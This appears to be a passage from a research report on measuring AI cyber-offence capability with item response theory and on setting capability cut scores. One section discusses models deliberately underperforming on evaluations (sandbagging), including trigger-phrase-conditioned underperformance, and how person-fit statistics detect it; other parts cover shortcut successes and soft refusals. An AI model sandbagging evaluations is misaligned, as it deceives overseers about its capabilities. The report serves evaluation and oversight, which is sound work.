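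CAISI's cyber scale and the CWE-bench scale both assume that cyber tasks measure a single ability, but there appears to be no published factor analysis or multidimensional IRT study of cyber tasks that tests this assumption.

### Several abilities and one threshold

Multidimensional IRT gives each system several abilities. With two, in the form that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of its textbook, uses to separate ordinary accuracy from resistance to attack, the formula is:

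log-odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

For cyber tasks, θ₁ might be skill at exploiting flaws and θ₂ skill at moving through a network. Each task has a separate discrimination for each ability, so a task that tests only exploitation has an a₂ of about zero.

A developer with few models can assign tasks to abilities in advance and check whether separating the abilities improves predictions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues did this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit of HarmBench using 81 models and 398 questions. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best single-ability model assigned the hidden results a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in longer text and requests for copyrighted text assigned them 77%. When they removed the copyright questions, which probably depend on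 what a model has memorised, the advantage fell to about one percentage point.

If cyber ability turns out to have several dimensions, the wording of the threshold determines how to combine them. The formula above lets a strength make up for a weakness. When both discriminations are 1, a system with abilities of 3 and −1 has the same chance on a task as a system with 1 and 1. In a whole attack, a strength may not make up for a weakness in this way. Suppose an attack has an exploit stage and a network stage, each of difficulty 1. The system with abilities of 1 and 1 has an even chance at each stage and completes the attack 25% of the time, while the system with 3 and −1 completes it about 10% of the time. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe diagnostic models that specify whether a task requires all of certain skills or any one of them.

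A system can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by meeting either of two conditions, so the threshold needs a separate cut score for each. If the two scores were averaged and compared with a single cut score of 1.5, a system at 2.4 for developing exploits and 0 for running whole attacks would average 1.2 and fall below it, even though it meets one condition. However, splitting the tasks equally between two scales would raise the standard error of each estimate by about 41%.

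### Tasks that stand or fall together

The standard error formula adds up the information from tasks as if each result were independent evidence. This is correct only if, among systems of equal ability, success on one task doesn't make success on another more likely. Steps in one cyber range break this assumption badly, because a system that gets stuck early also fails every later step. Tasks on one codebase can break it too, since a system that understands the code well has an advantage on all of them. For example, all 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in the same JavaScript engine.

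Liu and colleagues' results cluster in this way. In some ranges the best systems took over nearly the whole network, while in others they got no further than the entry point. To check for dependence, an analyst can subtract the predicted chance of success from each actual result and correlate what remains. If the remainders for tasks from the same range rise and fall together, the tasks are not independent. The variance of the ability estimate is then larger than the formula implies, by a factor of roughly:

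1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each range and ρ is the average correlation between their remainders. The single-attempt success rates that Liu and colleagues report for networks are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests 41 scored targets in their eight ranges, or about five per range. For 40 targets, five per range, each with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.32. If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error is 0.55. A system with an estimated ability of 0.7 would then be about 1.5 standard errors below a cut score of 1.5, rather than 2.5.

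Educational testers meet the same problem when several questions concern one reading passage. They call such a group a testlet and add a term for it:

log-odds of success = θ + γ − b

The testlet effect γ is a system's advantage or disadvantage on a particular range, beyond its general ability. It averages zero, and the analyst estimates how much it varies. If its standard deviation is 1 logit, the standard error of θ from eight ranges cannot fall below 0.35, however many steps each range has. With only two ranges, as in UK AISI's comparison of seven models, the minimum is 0.71. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 25 ranges. An evaluator who wants more precision should therefore build more ranges before adding steps to existing ones.

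A testlet effect doesn't fully describe steps that a system must complete in order, because failing one step makes completing the later ones impossible rather than less likely. For cyber ranges with such steps, the evaluator can score only the steps that a run reached, or treat the whole range as one task with several levels of success.

Jo and Wilson identify a kind of dependence that is more typical of AI. Psychometric models treat a person's slips as random, so they roughly cancel over many questions. A language model's errors can shift systematically with the wording of a task, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. The same people usually write all the tasks in a benchmark, in a similar style and with a common prompt. If that style lowers a system's performance by 0.3 logits on every task, its ability estimate will be 0.3 logits too low whether the test has ten tasks or a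 thousand. Writing several versions of each task helps if the analyst groups the versions together instead of counting them as new tasks.

### Tasks that are harder for some systems than for others

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) when systems of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving it. A difference in average scores does not establish DIF, because one group may be more able. In their audit, Stewart and colleagues found that closed models passed 78% of the HarmBench questions and open-weight models passed 51%, but no question showed DIF between the two groups.

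They did find DIF between developers. They sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated ability, compared the two groups within each band, and combined the comparisons across bands with the Mantel-Haenszel test. For example, if eight of ten models from one developer passed a question and four of ten equally able models from another did, the odds would differ by a factor of six, or 1.79 logits. To set a limit for chance differences, they simulated 5,000 tables with no DIF.

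The test flagged 13 of the 398 questions. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their ability at each question's type instead of their overall ability, only one question was still flagged. Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from forcing several abilities onto one scale. But the narrower ability estimates used the same questions that the test was checking, so they could also have hidden real differences between the developers. Models from the same developer are also related, which makes the effective groups even smaller than 21 and 11.

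For a threshold, differences between generations matter more than differences between developers, because evaluators score new models with difficulties estimated from old ones. Suppose 40% of the tasks are 1.5 logits easier for a new generation than the old estimates imply. A new system's ability estimate will then be about 0.6 logits higher than the other tasks alone would give. If those tasks put it at 1.0, its estimate will be about 1.6, above a cut score of 1.5.

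A developer with 24 older models and six newer ones could hardly detect such a shift in difficulty by checking each task separately. If each model provides 0.2 of information about a task's difficulty, the difference between the generations has a standard error of about 1.0 logit. After correcting for false alarms across 100 tasks, the developer would notice only shifts of at least about 3.5 logits. It could detect much smaller shifts by naming suspect groups of tasks in advance and comparing group averages. For example, the difference in average shift between 50 tasks with published solutions and 50 without has a standard error of about 0.2 logits, assuming the six new models are unrelated.

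### Leaks, shortcuts and changed training

Contamination is the most obvious reason tasks would become easier for newer models. If solutions appear online after one generation finishes training and before the next begins, only the newer models can have learned them.

A drop in scores on fresh tasks does not by itself prove contamination, because the fresh tasks may be harder. In the figures that noze reproduces, GPT‑5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on ExploitBench to 11.5% on the version with recent flaws, a drop of about 3.3 logits. If the recent flaws are that much harder for every model, Astra's 39% on them would correspond to about 95% on the original, not far below its actual 100%. The two models' results are therefore compatible with a harder test and no special advantage for Astra, but also with contamination of both models. Because Astra solved everything in the original set, an analyst can't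 measure how much easier that set was for it.

Keeping some tasks private makes it easier to detect whether leaked solutions have raised scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks and held back 150. On average, systems' scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 percentage points, and the rankings correlated at 0.82. Hy4 Preview had the largest difference in favour of the public set, at 7.8 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the largest in favour of the private set, at 6.3 points. These results predate the tasks' release, so they provide a baseline. If later models' public scores exceed their private scores by markedly more than this baseline implies, leaked solutions will be a likely explanation.

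Models may also score higher because they are familiar with a test's format. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that systems trained on written solutions from hacking competitions may improve on tests drawn from the same events without becoming better at hacking in general. To tell familiarity from skill, evaluators can give the system new tasks that require the same skill in another format. If the gain carries over, the newer model is more capable in that area and the original tasks should stay in the test, perhaps as a measure of a separate ability. If the gain appears only in the old tasks or their format, evaluators should remove those tasks from the ability estimate.

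Shortcuts cause a related error. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* classed 62% of the successes on Cybench as genuine, compared with 81% to 86% on two other sets. Counting only genuine successes would lower the median success rate on Cybench from 36% to roughly 22%, a difference of about 0.7 logits. Systems that take shortcuts more often will gain more from them.

Grading errors can favour one group in the same way. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula for a grader that wrongly accepts some failures:

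observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If two systems both succeed 30% of the time, and the grader passes every success but also passes 10% of the second system's failures, the second will appear to succeed 37% of the time, which looks exactly like differential item functioning (DIF). Programs that check for a piece of hidden text seldom make such errors, but a language model judging written vulnerability reports might.

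### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

The errors described so far mostly raise scores, but a system that doesn't use its full ability will score too low and may miss a cut score it could reach.

Evaluators handle refusals differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted them as failures, while Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs that Opus 4.7 refused to continue. If a system refuses a fifth of its tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 40% when refusals count as failures and 50% when they are excluded, a difference of 0.41 logits. Excluding refusals is better for estimating ability, but it still distorts the estimate if the system refuses mainly harder or more dangerous tasks.

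The problem can grow from one model generation to the next. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If evaluators tested both models with such refusals in place, they could underestimate Astra's improvement over Sol. Some refusals are also hard to spot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" on Cybench by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which offered general advice on strategy without trying to solve the problem. An automatic grader records these as ordinary failures, so someone has to read the transcripts to find them.

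Deliberate underperformance on a test, often called sandbagging, may leave no such trace in the text, but it can produce an odd pattern of results. Person-fit statistics measure how odd a pattern is. The statistic l_z starts from the log-likelihood of the system's results at its estimated ability:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of success on that task. Subtracting the expected value of l from l and dividing the result by the standard deviation of l gives l_z. A strongly negative value means the system failed tasks it should have solved, solved tasks it should have failed, or both.

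In the earlier five-task example, with difficulties from −2 to 2, the Rasch model gives the same ability estimate, 0.59, to a system that solves the three easiest tasks and one that solves the three hardest. The first pattern has an l_z of about 1.0. The second is about 400 times less probable and has an l_z of about −4.4.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic in August 2026 by instructing models to be as cautious as possible on 196 HarmBench questions. In some runs the instruction applied throughout, and in others it applied only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of normal models, the statistic flagged 80% to 100% of the selective cases, depending on how the instruction was worded. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniform change in behaviour looks much like an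 ordinary system with a different ability.

Detecting a uniform change requires comparing a model's new ability estimate with an earlier one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with a 40-question test and caught 84% of the uniform cases. The two methods together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of case. A newly trained model has no earlier estimate, so a developer would need to compare it with saved versions from its training or with another version of the same model.

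These detection rates may not carry over to cyber tests. HarmBench counts a refusal as a success, so the instructed models scored higher than usual, whereas a system hiding its cyber ability would have to fail tasks it could solve. The models were also following an instruction, and a system trained to underperform might behave less conspicuously. There were only about ten runs for each combination of wording and type.

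An alarm from a person-fit test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove selective underperformance. If one run in 20 involved selective underperformance, and the test caught 90% of those runs but also flagged about 10% of the others, only about a third of the alarms would be real. Unexpected patterns of results also often have innocent causes. GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 14% of the tasks that Irregular had predicted would be easy and 17% of those it had predicted would be hard. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also found that some models did better on Cybench's hard problems than on its medium ones. The difficulty ratings may be wrong for AI, or the hard problems may happen to suit the model. A person-fit test that relied on those ratings would raise many false alarms.

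### What the ability estimate refers to

Even if the scale passes all these checks, people can disagree about what an ability score means. Accuracy is the share of a defined set of tasks that a system solves, whereas IRT infers ability from the results of a pool of systems. Jo and Wilson argue that these are different theories of capability and that evaluators should state which one they are using.

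Two systems with the same accuracy can receive very different ability estimates. Suppose a test has ten tasks with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5, all of difficulty 0. One system solves only the first ten and another solves only the second ten. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the two-parameter model estimates their abilities at 0.86 and −0.86. The difference comes entirely from the discriminations, which the analyst estimated from other systems. If the analyst recalibrated with a different pool of systems, both ability estimates could change even though neither system had attempted any new tasks.

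Differences across systems also may not show how any one system works. Exploit and network skills may rise together across a pool of models because developers have been making their models larger and better at everything. That correlation would support a single ability scale for those models, but it might not hold for a model trained heavily on one skill and not the other.

Accuracy avoids these difficulties and is closer to the language of the policies. A developer could define a class of targets, draw a random sample and report the share that its model compromises, without assuming any hidden trait. But nobody has a complete list of hardened real-world systems to sample from. Test sets also have to be replaced over time, and accuracy on an old set can't be compared directly with accuracy on a new one.

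One reply is that evaluators don't need to settle what ability is if they can test what it predicts. They could run the two systems with equal accuracy on new tasks. If the system with the higher ability estimate consistently solves more of them, the estimate adds information beyond accuracy. Jo and Wilson discuss a similar view that prioritizes predicting real-world outcomes. They accept that these outcomes may be the final test, but argue that evaluators still need an explicit theory to know what a score is supposed to predict.

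Comparing predictions can rule out some statistical models. In Stewart and colleagues' audit, the single-ability Rasch model gave the hidden results a typical probability of 72%, while the more flexible two-parameter version gave them only 63%. But the comparison doesn't always favor one model. Dividing HarmBench into three abilities by type of request predicted results almost exactly as well as dividing it into seven by type of harm, though the two divisions describe the AI systems quite differently.

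A developer can at least give a cut score a meaning that others can check. Suppose it sets the score at 1.5 and names a reference set of 60 tasks, 20 each at difficulties 0, 1 and 2. A system exactly at the cut score should solve about 36 of them. If new systems with estimated abilities near 1.5 regularly solved 50, the developer would know that the scale no longer fitted them, regardless of what it believed ability to be.

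## Setting the cut score

The cut score of 1.5 in the earlier examples was an assumption. Examiners set cut scores through standard setting, a procedure that turns a verbal standard, such as "fit to practise nursing", into a point on a score scale. A panel of experts recommends the point, and an authorized body adopts, adjusts or rejects it. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) cites a 1986 catalogue that already listed 38 ways to run the panel. In the Angoff and Bookmark methods the experts judge tasks, and in the contrasting groups method they judge test-takers.

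### The Angoff method

William Angoff described his method in 1971. Each expert imagines a "minimally acceptable person", someone who only just deserves to pass, and decides for each question whether that person could answer it. The passing score is the number of questions judged answerable. In a footnote, Angoff suggested asking for a probability instead, and this became the usual version. The sum of the probabilities is the score a borderline candidate should get on average.

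Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. In the first round, the judges' average estimates ranged from 57% to 82%. Judges on such panels usually see one another's ratings before they rate again, and often see how real candidates did. In the second round, the range narrowed to 63% to 79%, with an average of 73.8%, so the passing mark, rounded up, was 8 out of 10. The spread of the final ratings gives that average a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This probably understates how much a new panel's average would differ, because judges who have seen one another's ratings are no longer independent.

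A developer could run the method for a cyber threshold as follows:

1. Describe the borderline system, the one that only just meets the capability threshold, in more detail than the policy does.
2. Recruit security experts, show them the tasks and solutions, and have them attempt a few.
3. Have each expert privately record the chance that the borderline system would solve each task in one attempt, with a stated scaffold and token budget.
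4. Show the experts the spread of their estimates and the results of real systems, let them discuss both, and collect a second set of estimates.
5. Add up the average estimates, and find the ability at which the item response model predicts that number of successes.

Suppose a panel gives these estimates for five tasks, each with a discrimination of 1:

| Task difficulty | Panel's average estimate | Ability implied by that estimate |
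|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 35% | 2.4 |

The estimates add up to 3.1 tasks, which corresponds to a cut score of 1.7. The implied ability doubles from the easiest task to the hardest, although every row would imply the same ability if the experts had pictured a system that behaves as the Rasch model predicts. The cut score therefore depends on which tasks the panel saw. Using only the three easiest tasks would give a cut score of about 1.4, and using only the two hardest would give about 2.1. An analyst can calculate the implied abilities between rounds and show them to the panel.

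Imagining the borderline candidate is difficult even when the candidates are people. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) reports James Impara and Barbara Plake's finding that teachers who knew both the test and their students were not very accurate at predicting how many borderline students would answer a question correctly. In 1993 a National Academy of Education review of US school assessments called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed", partly because panellists might be unable to form a stable idea of a borderline student, and recommended that those assessments stop using it. Cizek noted in 1996 that researchers had hardly tested this claim.

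Security experts would have a harder job than the teachers because they have worked with many junior and senior colleagues but never with a population of borderline AI systems. An expert who reasons from human colleagues will tend to assume the system has a human pattern of strengths, even though tasks that are hard for people can be easy for AI, and vice versa.

One remedy is to ask experts about a real test-taker. Impara and Plake had teachers think of an actual borderline student and judge, yes or no, whether that student would answer each question correctly. The cut score was similar to the Angoff method's, and the ratings varied less, although a later study by other researchers found that they varied more. Security experts could do the same with a model whose transcripts they have read. However, yes-or-no answers lose information. If a borderline system has a 60% chance of solving each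 of 20 tasks, a perfectly accurate expert will answer yes to all of them and set the cut score at 20, though the system would solve 12 on average.

### The Bookmark method

The Bookmark method, which dates from 1996, gives the experts a booklet with one task per page, from easiest to hardest. Each expert places a marker at the first task on which the borderline candidate's chance of success would drop below a set rate, usually 67%. An analyst converts each marker into the ability at which a candidate would have exactly that chance on the marked task, and averages the results:

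cut score = b + ln(r / (1 − r)) / a

Here r is the required success rate, and a and b are the marked task's discrimination and difficulty. The formulas Cizek and colleagues give for the two-parameter model multiply a by 1.7, a common convention in educational testing. A developer that used software that follows this convention without rescaling the discriminations would add 0.42 logits for a 67% success rate instead of 0.71.

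For cyber, the booklet would list tasks in order of difficulty, as estimated in calibration. For each task, experts would judge whether a system that only just meets the threshold would still solve it two times in three. They would not have to estimate a probability for every task, and the order would already reflect what is hard for AI. However, the marker for a high threshold would probably fall in the last pages, among tasks that no model has solved. The order of those tasks would come mostly from human completion times.

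The cut score can be higher than the marker's page number. In a British reading test for 11-year-olds, none of the 12 panellists placed the marker beyond page 6 of a 50-page booklet, yet the cut score was about 15 out of 50 points. This is because a pupil with a 67% chance of answering an early question correctly also has some chance on many later ones.

In the same test, the question on page 6 was slightly more difficult than the one on page 5, but it also had a higher discrimination, so a pupil needed less ability to have a 67% chance of answering it correctly (−1.517 compared with −1.492). A panellist who moved the marker from page 5 to page 6 to set a higher standard would have lowered the cut score. Ordering the tasks by the ability needed at the chosen success rate, instead of by difficulty (b), avoids this problem.

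### Which success rate matters for harm

Suppose the panel's marker falls on a task with a difficulty of 0.8 and a discrimination of 1. The cut score then depends heavily on the success rate:

| Required success rate | Cut score |
|---|---|
| 10% | −1.4 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 67% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.2 |

The 10% row follows a proposal by Irregular to plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and define the system's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve crosses a set rate, such as 10%. A system with an ability of −1.4 has a 10% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0.8, so its capability level is 0.8.

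The top and bottom rows are 3.6 logits apart, or about 620 points in CAISI's units. By comparison, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 460 points apart on CAISI's overall scale.

In principle, the choice of success rate should not affect the cut score, because the panel should move its marker to compensate. A system with an 80% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.8 has a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2.2, so experts who switched from 80% to 50% should move the marker to the harder task and get the same cut score. Cizek and colleagues leave open whether panellists can apply some rates more consistently than others. If panellists don't move the marker far enough, the threshold will depend partly on the chosen rate.

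The reasons for choosing a particular success rate are usually technical. Cizek and colleagues cite one analysis that favours 67% for the two-parameter model because that rate maximises information, and another that favours 50% for the Rasch model because that rate makes the cut score equal to the task's difficulty. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) used 67% for all panellists in one session on adult literacy. Succeeding two times in three is a sensible sign that someone has mastered a skill, but an attacker may need to succeed only once.

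The right rate for harm therefore depends on how often an attacker can try. Turning round the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the success rate per attempt, r, needed for an overall chance R in k attempts:

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

For an even chance overall on the same task:

| Attempts | Success rate needed per attempt | Cut score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 13% | −1.1 |
| 20 | 3.4% | −2.5 |

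Irregular's 10% success rate is not especially cautious for exploits that an attacker can develop on private copies of software, and a cut score set at 80% would come far too late. A higher rate is easier to defend for an attack on a single guarded network. The size of the damage also matters, because an attack that would cost a billion dollars has an expected cost of $100 million at a 10% success rate. Waiting until a system is reliable therefore makes little sense. A developer should choose the rate for each part of its threshold before the panel meets, and explain to the experts how many attempts it represents.

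### Judging systems instead of tasks

In the contrasting groups method, experts use evidence from outside the test to sort real test-takers into those who meet the standard and those who don't. Both groups then take the test. An analyst plots the share judged competent at each score, smooths the curve, and often sets the cut score where the curve crosses 50%. For cyber, the experts would classify existing systems using red-team findings and records of misuse, and the analyst would fit the curve to the systems' estimated abilities.

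The experts judge real systems and no longer need to imagine anything, but few systems lie above a high threshold. Suppose they judge that five systems with abilities between −0.2 and 1.1 fall short and that one with an ability of 2.3 qualifies. Every cut score between 1.1 and 2.3 classifies all six correctly, so the data cannot narrow the range further. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical also drew partly on exploit benchmarks, so using it to set a cut score on those benchmarks would be partly circular. The expert tests of a hardened browser and operating system would be better evidence.

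A related method sets the cut score at the median score of the test-takers whom experts consider borderline. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cyber without definitive evidence, would fit naturally in this group. But one or two models are too few for a stable median. Cizek also cites a warning that experts tend to put anyone they know too little about in the borderline group.

The Body of Work method has experts judge whole pieces of work without seeing the scores. In an example from Cizek and colleagues, 20 panellists sort 40 pieces of student work into levels. Logistic regression then gives preliminary cut scores, and in a second round the panellists examine more work with scores near those cuts. Security experts could read complete records of attempted attacks by systems of known ability and judge whether each record shows the capability described in the policy. They would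 probably find this the most natural of these methods, since it resembles reviewing a colleague's penetration test. But there are no records from systems more capable than existing ones, so the experts would still have to extrapolate to set a threshold well above current models.

### Working back from harm

Instead of asking which systems meet a description, a developer can decide how much harm is tolerable and work out the ability at which AI would cause more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models with this kind of calculation in mind. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and each multiplies four factors:

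expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker must complete every step of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. With ten steps at 80% each, an attack succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raised the chance at each step to 90%, the attack would succeed 35% of the time, so modest help at every step could triple the number of successful attacks.

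Murray and colleagues first used threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached took part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, but its ten factors at five levels of AI capability still required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

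The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's capability. Experts far from the group's average should have been less certain of their answers, but often were not. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of that expert's range averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was only 0.08.

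The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds such gaps, and the increase in total risk predicted by the human experts could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The simulated estimates therefore seem a poor substitute for human estimates of the factors on which people disagree most.

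Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this may be partly an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the skewed baselines, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

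Suppose a developer will tolerate at most three times the baseline harm, and two experts disagree about how quickly harm rises with ability. Both assume that AI has no effect at an ability of 0 and that harm grows by a constant percentage per logit. One expects five times the baseline harm at an ability of 2, which puts the cut score at 1.4. The other expects 50 times, which puts it at 0.6. This tenfold disagreement moves the cut score by 0.8 logits, much less than changing the success rate from 10% to 80% would. The disagreement would matter more if harm rose slowly with ability.

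In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are wrong to set thresholds that class a model as risky above a fixed point and safe below it, without giving probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. Each node represents an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows how one quantity affects another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities throughout the network.

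The network can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. For example, an expert's estimate that an attack succeeds 20% of the time might count as ten observations. If testers then see six successes in ten attempts, the combined estimate is 40%. The expert's estimate matters less as testers collect more data.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not estimate a threshold. Their network would give a probability of harm, and a developer would still have to decide how high a probability is too high. That decision would at least be about harm instead of a test score, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widely agreed criteria for making it.

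They also point to companies that already use numbers. Meta's policy, for example, refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. A developer could use human completion times to place this on the ability scale. In the calibration example, each doubling of time adds 0.75 logits, so a month of work (160 hours) corresponds to a difficulty of about 5.5. But the longest task in that example took 16 hours, so the estimate extrapolates more than three doublings beyond the data.

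### What assistance does for novices

Trials with people can test whether a given level of AI ability produces a given level of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 participants three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, and randomly gave half of the participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

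AI's effects on completing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests AI helped them get started more than it helped them carry out the attack.

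A trial of this size could easily miss an important effect. If it had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, the 95% interval around an 18-point gain could run from about −4 to 40 points. Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported very different results in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model act on a computer, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

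Together, these results place the cut score for "lets a novice complete these attacks" roughly between the ability of the 2025 models as chatbots and that of the 2026 models in Claude Code. Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two studies, so this range applies to each model and scaffold together. The follow-up also tested agents without a new group of novices. Sperisen and colleagues assume that a novice could install Claude Code and use it in the same way. This is plausible, but a trial could check it. The challenges also had no active defenders, so the cut score for attacks on a monitored company would be higher.

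### Rules for several abilities

A threshold with two sufficient conditions, such as OpenAI's Critical, needs a cut score for each condition. Irregular's rule is more general. Attackers can usually cause the same harm through different combinations of capabilities, so the rule sets minimum levels for each combination, and a system poses the risk if it meets every minimum for any one combination.

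Suppose one sufficient set requires 2.0 for exploit development and 0.5 for moving through a network. Another requires 1.5 for deceiving people and 1.0 for moving through a network.

| System | Exploit development | Deceiving people | Network movement | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Meets the exploit set |
| Y | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Meets neither |

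An average would rank Y as more dangerous, but only X has everything it needs for one kind of attack. The rule also has a weakness, because Y narrowly misses both sets and may be almost as dangerous as X. A developer could instead estimate the chance of completing an attack by each route and compare the combined chance with a limit. Murray and colleagues use this kind of calculation within a single step of an attack. If two independent techniques work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who needs both succeeds 12% of the time. An attacker who needs only one succeeds 58% of the time if they can try both, and at most 40% of the time if they can try only one.

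A rule that requires several minimums at once can also exclude far more systems than its designers expect. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976) describes a Florida school district that replaced an IQ limit for special classes with a definition that required pupils to meet criteria on several measures at once. Few pupils met them all, and in September 1975 the rest arrived in ordinary classrooms whose teachers were unprepared. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old rule. A developer can avoid this by applying a proposed rule to existing systems before adopting it. If the rule places a system below the threshold even though experts have already seen it carry out the attack in question, at least one minimum is too high.

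### The charge that cut scores are arbitrary

Gene Glass, an education researcher, raised the more basic objection that every attempt to derive a cut score was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He argued that skill runs continuously from none to excellence, and that no point separates people who can cope from people who cannot. For example, any minimum typing speed for a secretary would have exceptions.

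Glass compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that toxicologists gave up in the 1920s because no single dose separates harmless from fatal. Similarly, the chance of serious harm does not jump at 1.5 logits of cyber ability, and it presumably rises gradually on either side.

Glass had evidence that different methods produce different cut scores. In a 1976 study, eight judges used two methods to set a passing score for the same 180-question professional examination. When they sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimated success on each group of questions, the passing score was 69%. When they crossed out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise, it was 46%. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass under the higher standard and 63% under the lower. If all the questions were equally hard, the gap between the two scores would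 be about one logit. Nearly thirty years later, the National Research Council observed that different methods had led to "widely disparate cut scores".

Glass preferred to judge change in performance, because people agree more readily that performance has improved than that it is good enough. He admitted that someone must still decide how much change matters. With AI, this approach could also let small gains add up unnoticed. If each model is 0.5 logits more able than the last, no single step looks alarming, but five steps multiply the odds of success on any task by about 12. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise policies that compare new models with earlier ones, because they think such policies can gradually normalise an intolerable risk.

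Glass's critics replied that a judgement need not be capricious. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, where a decision is legitimate because people followed a rational procedure, even if there is no true answer to find. The philosopher Michael Scriven told Glass that having no standards would do more harm than having arbitrary ones. Scriven's reply is especially strong for AI, because a developer that refuses to set a cut score still has to decide whether to release the model, and will make the same judgement with less scrutiny.

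The professional standards for testing give this reply some support. According to Cizek and colleagues, under these standards testers should document the judges' qualifications, instructions and level of agreement, and estimate how often a second test would classify people the same way. Where feasible, testers should also base cut scores on data that relate test results to relevant outcomes.

A developer could meet the first of these demands by publishing the panel's ratings and reasons. It should also repeat the exercise with a separate panel and a different method, since a second panel using the same method would not reveal the kind of gap that Glass described. If the two cut scores were 1.3 and 1.9 logits, outsiders would know the cut score was uncertain by several tenths of a logit, and the developer would have to justify choosing the higher one.

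The choice of panel matters too, because a developer's own staff have an interest in a high cut score. Richard Jaeger, a measurement specialist, proposed drawing a separate panel from each group with a legitimate stake and using the lowest of the panels' median recommendations. If the medians were 1.9 for developers, 1.5 for independent researchers and 1.2 for people who defend hospital networks, the cut score would be 1.2. The most cautious group therefore sets the cut score, which is reasonable if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a safe one.

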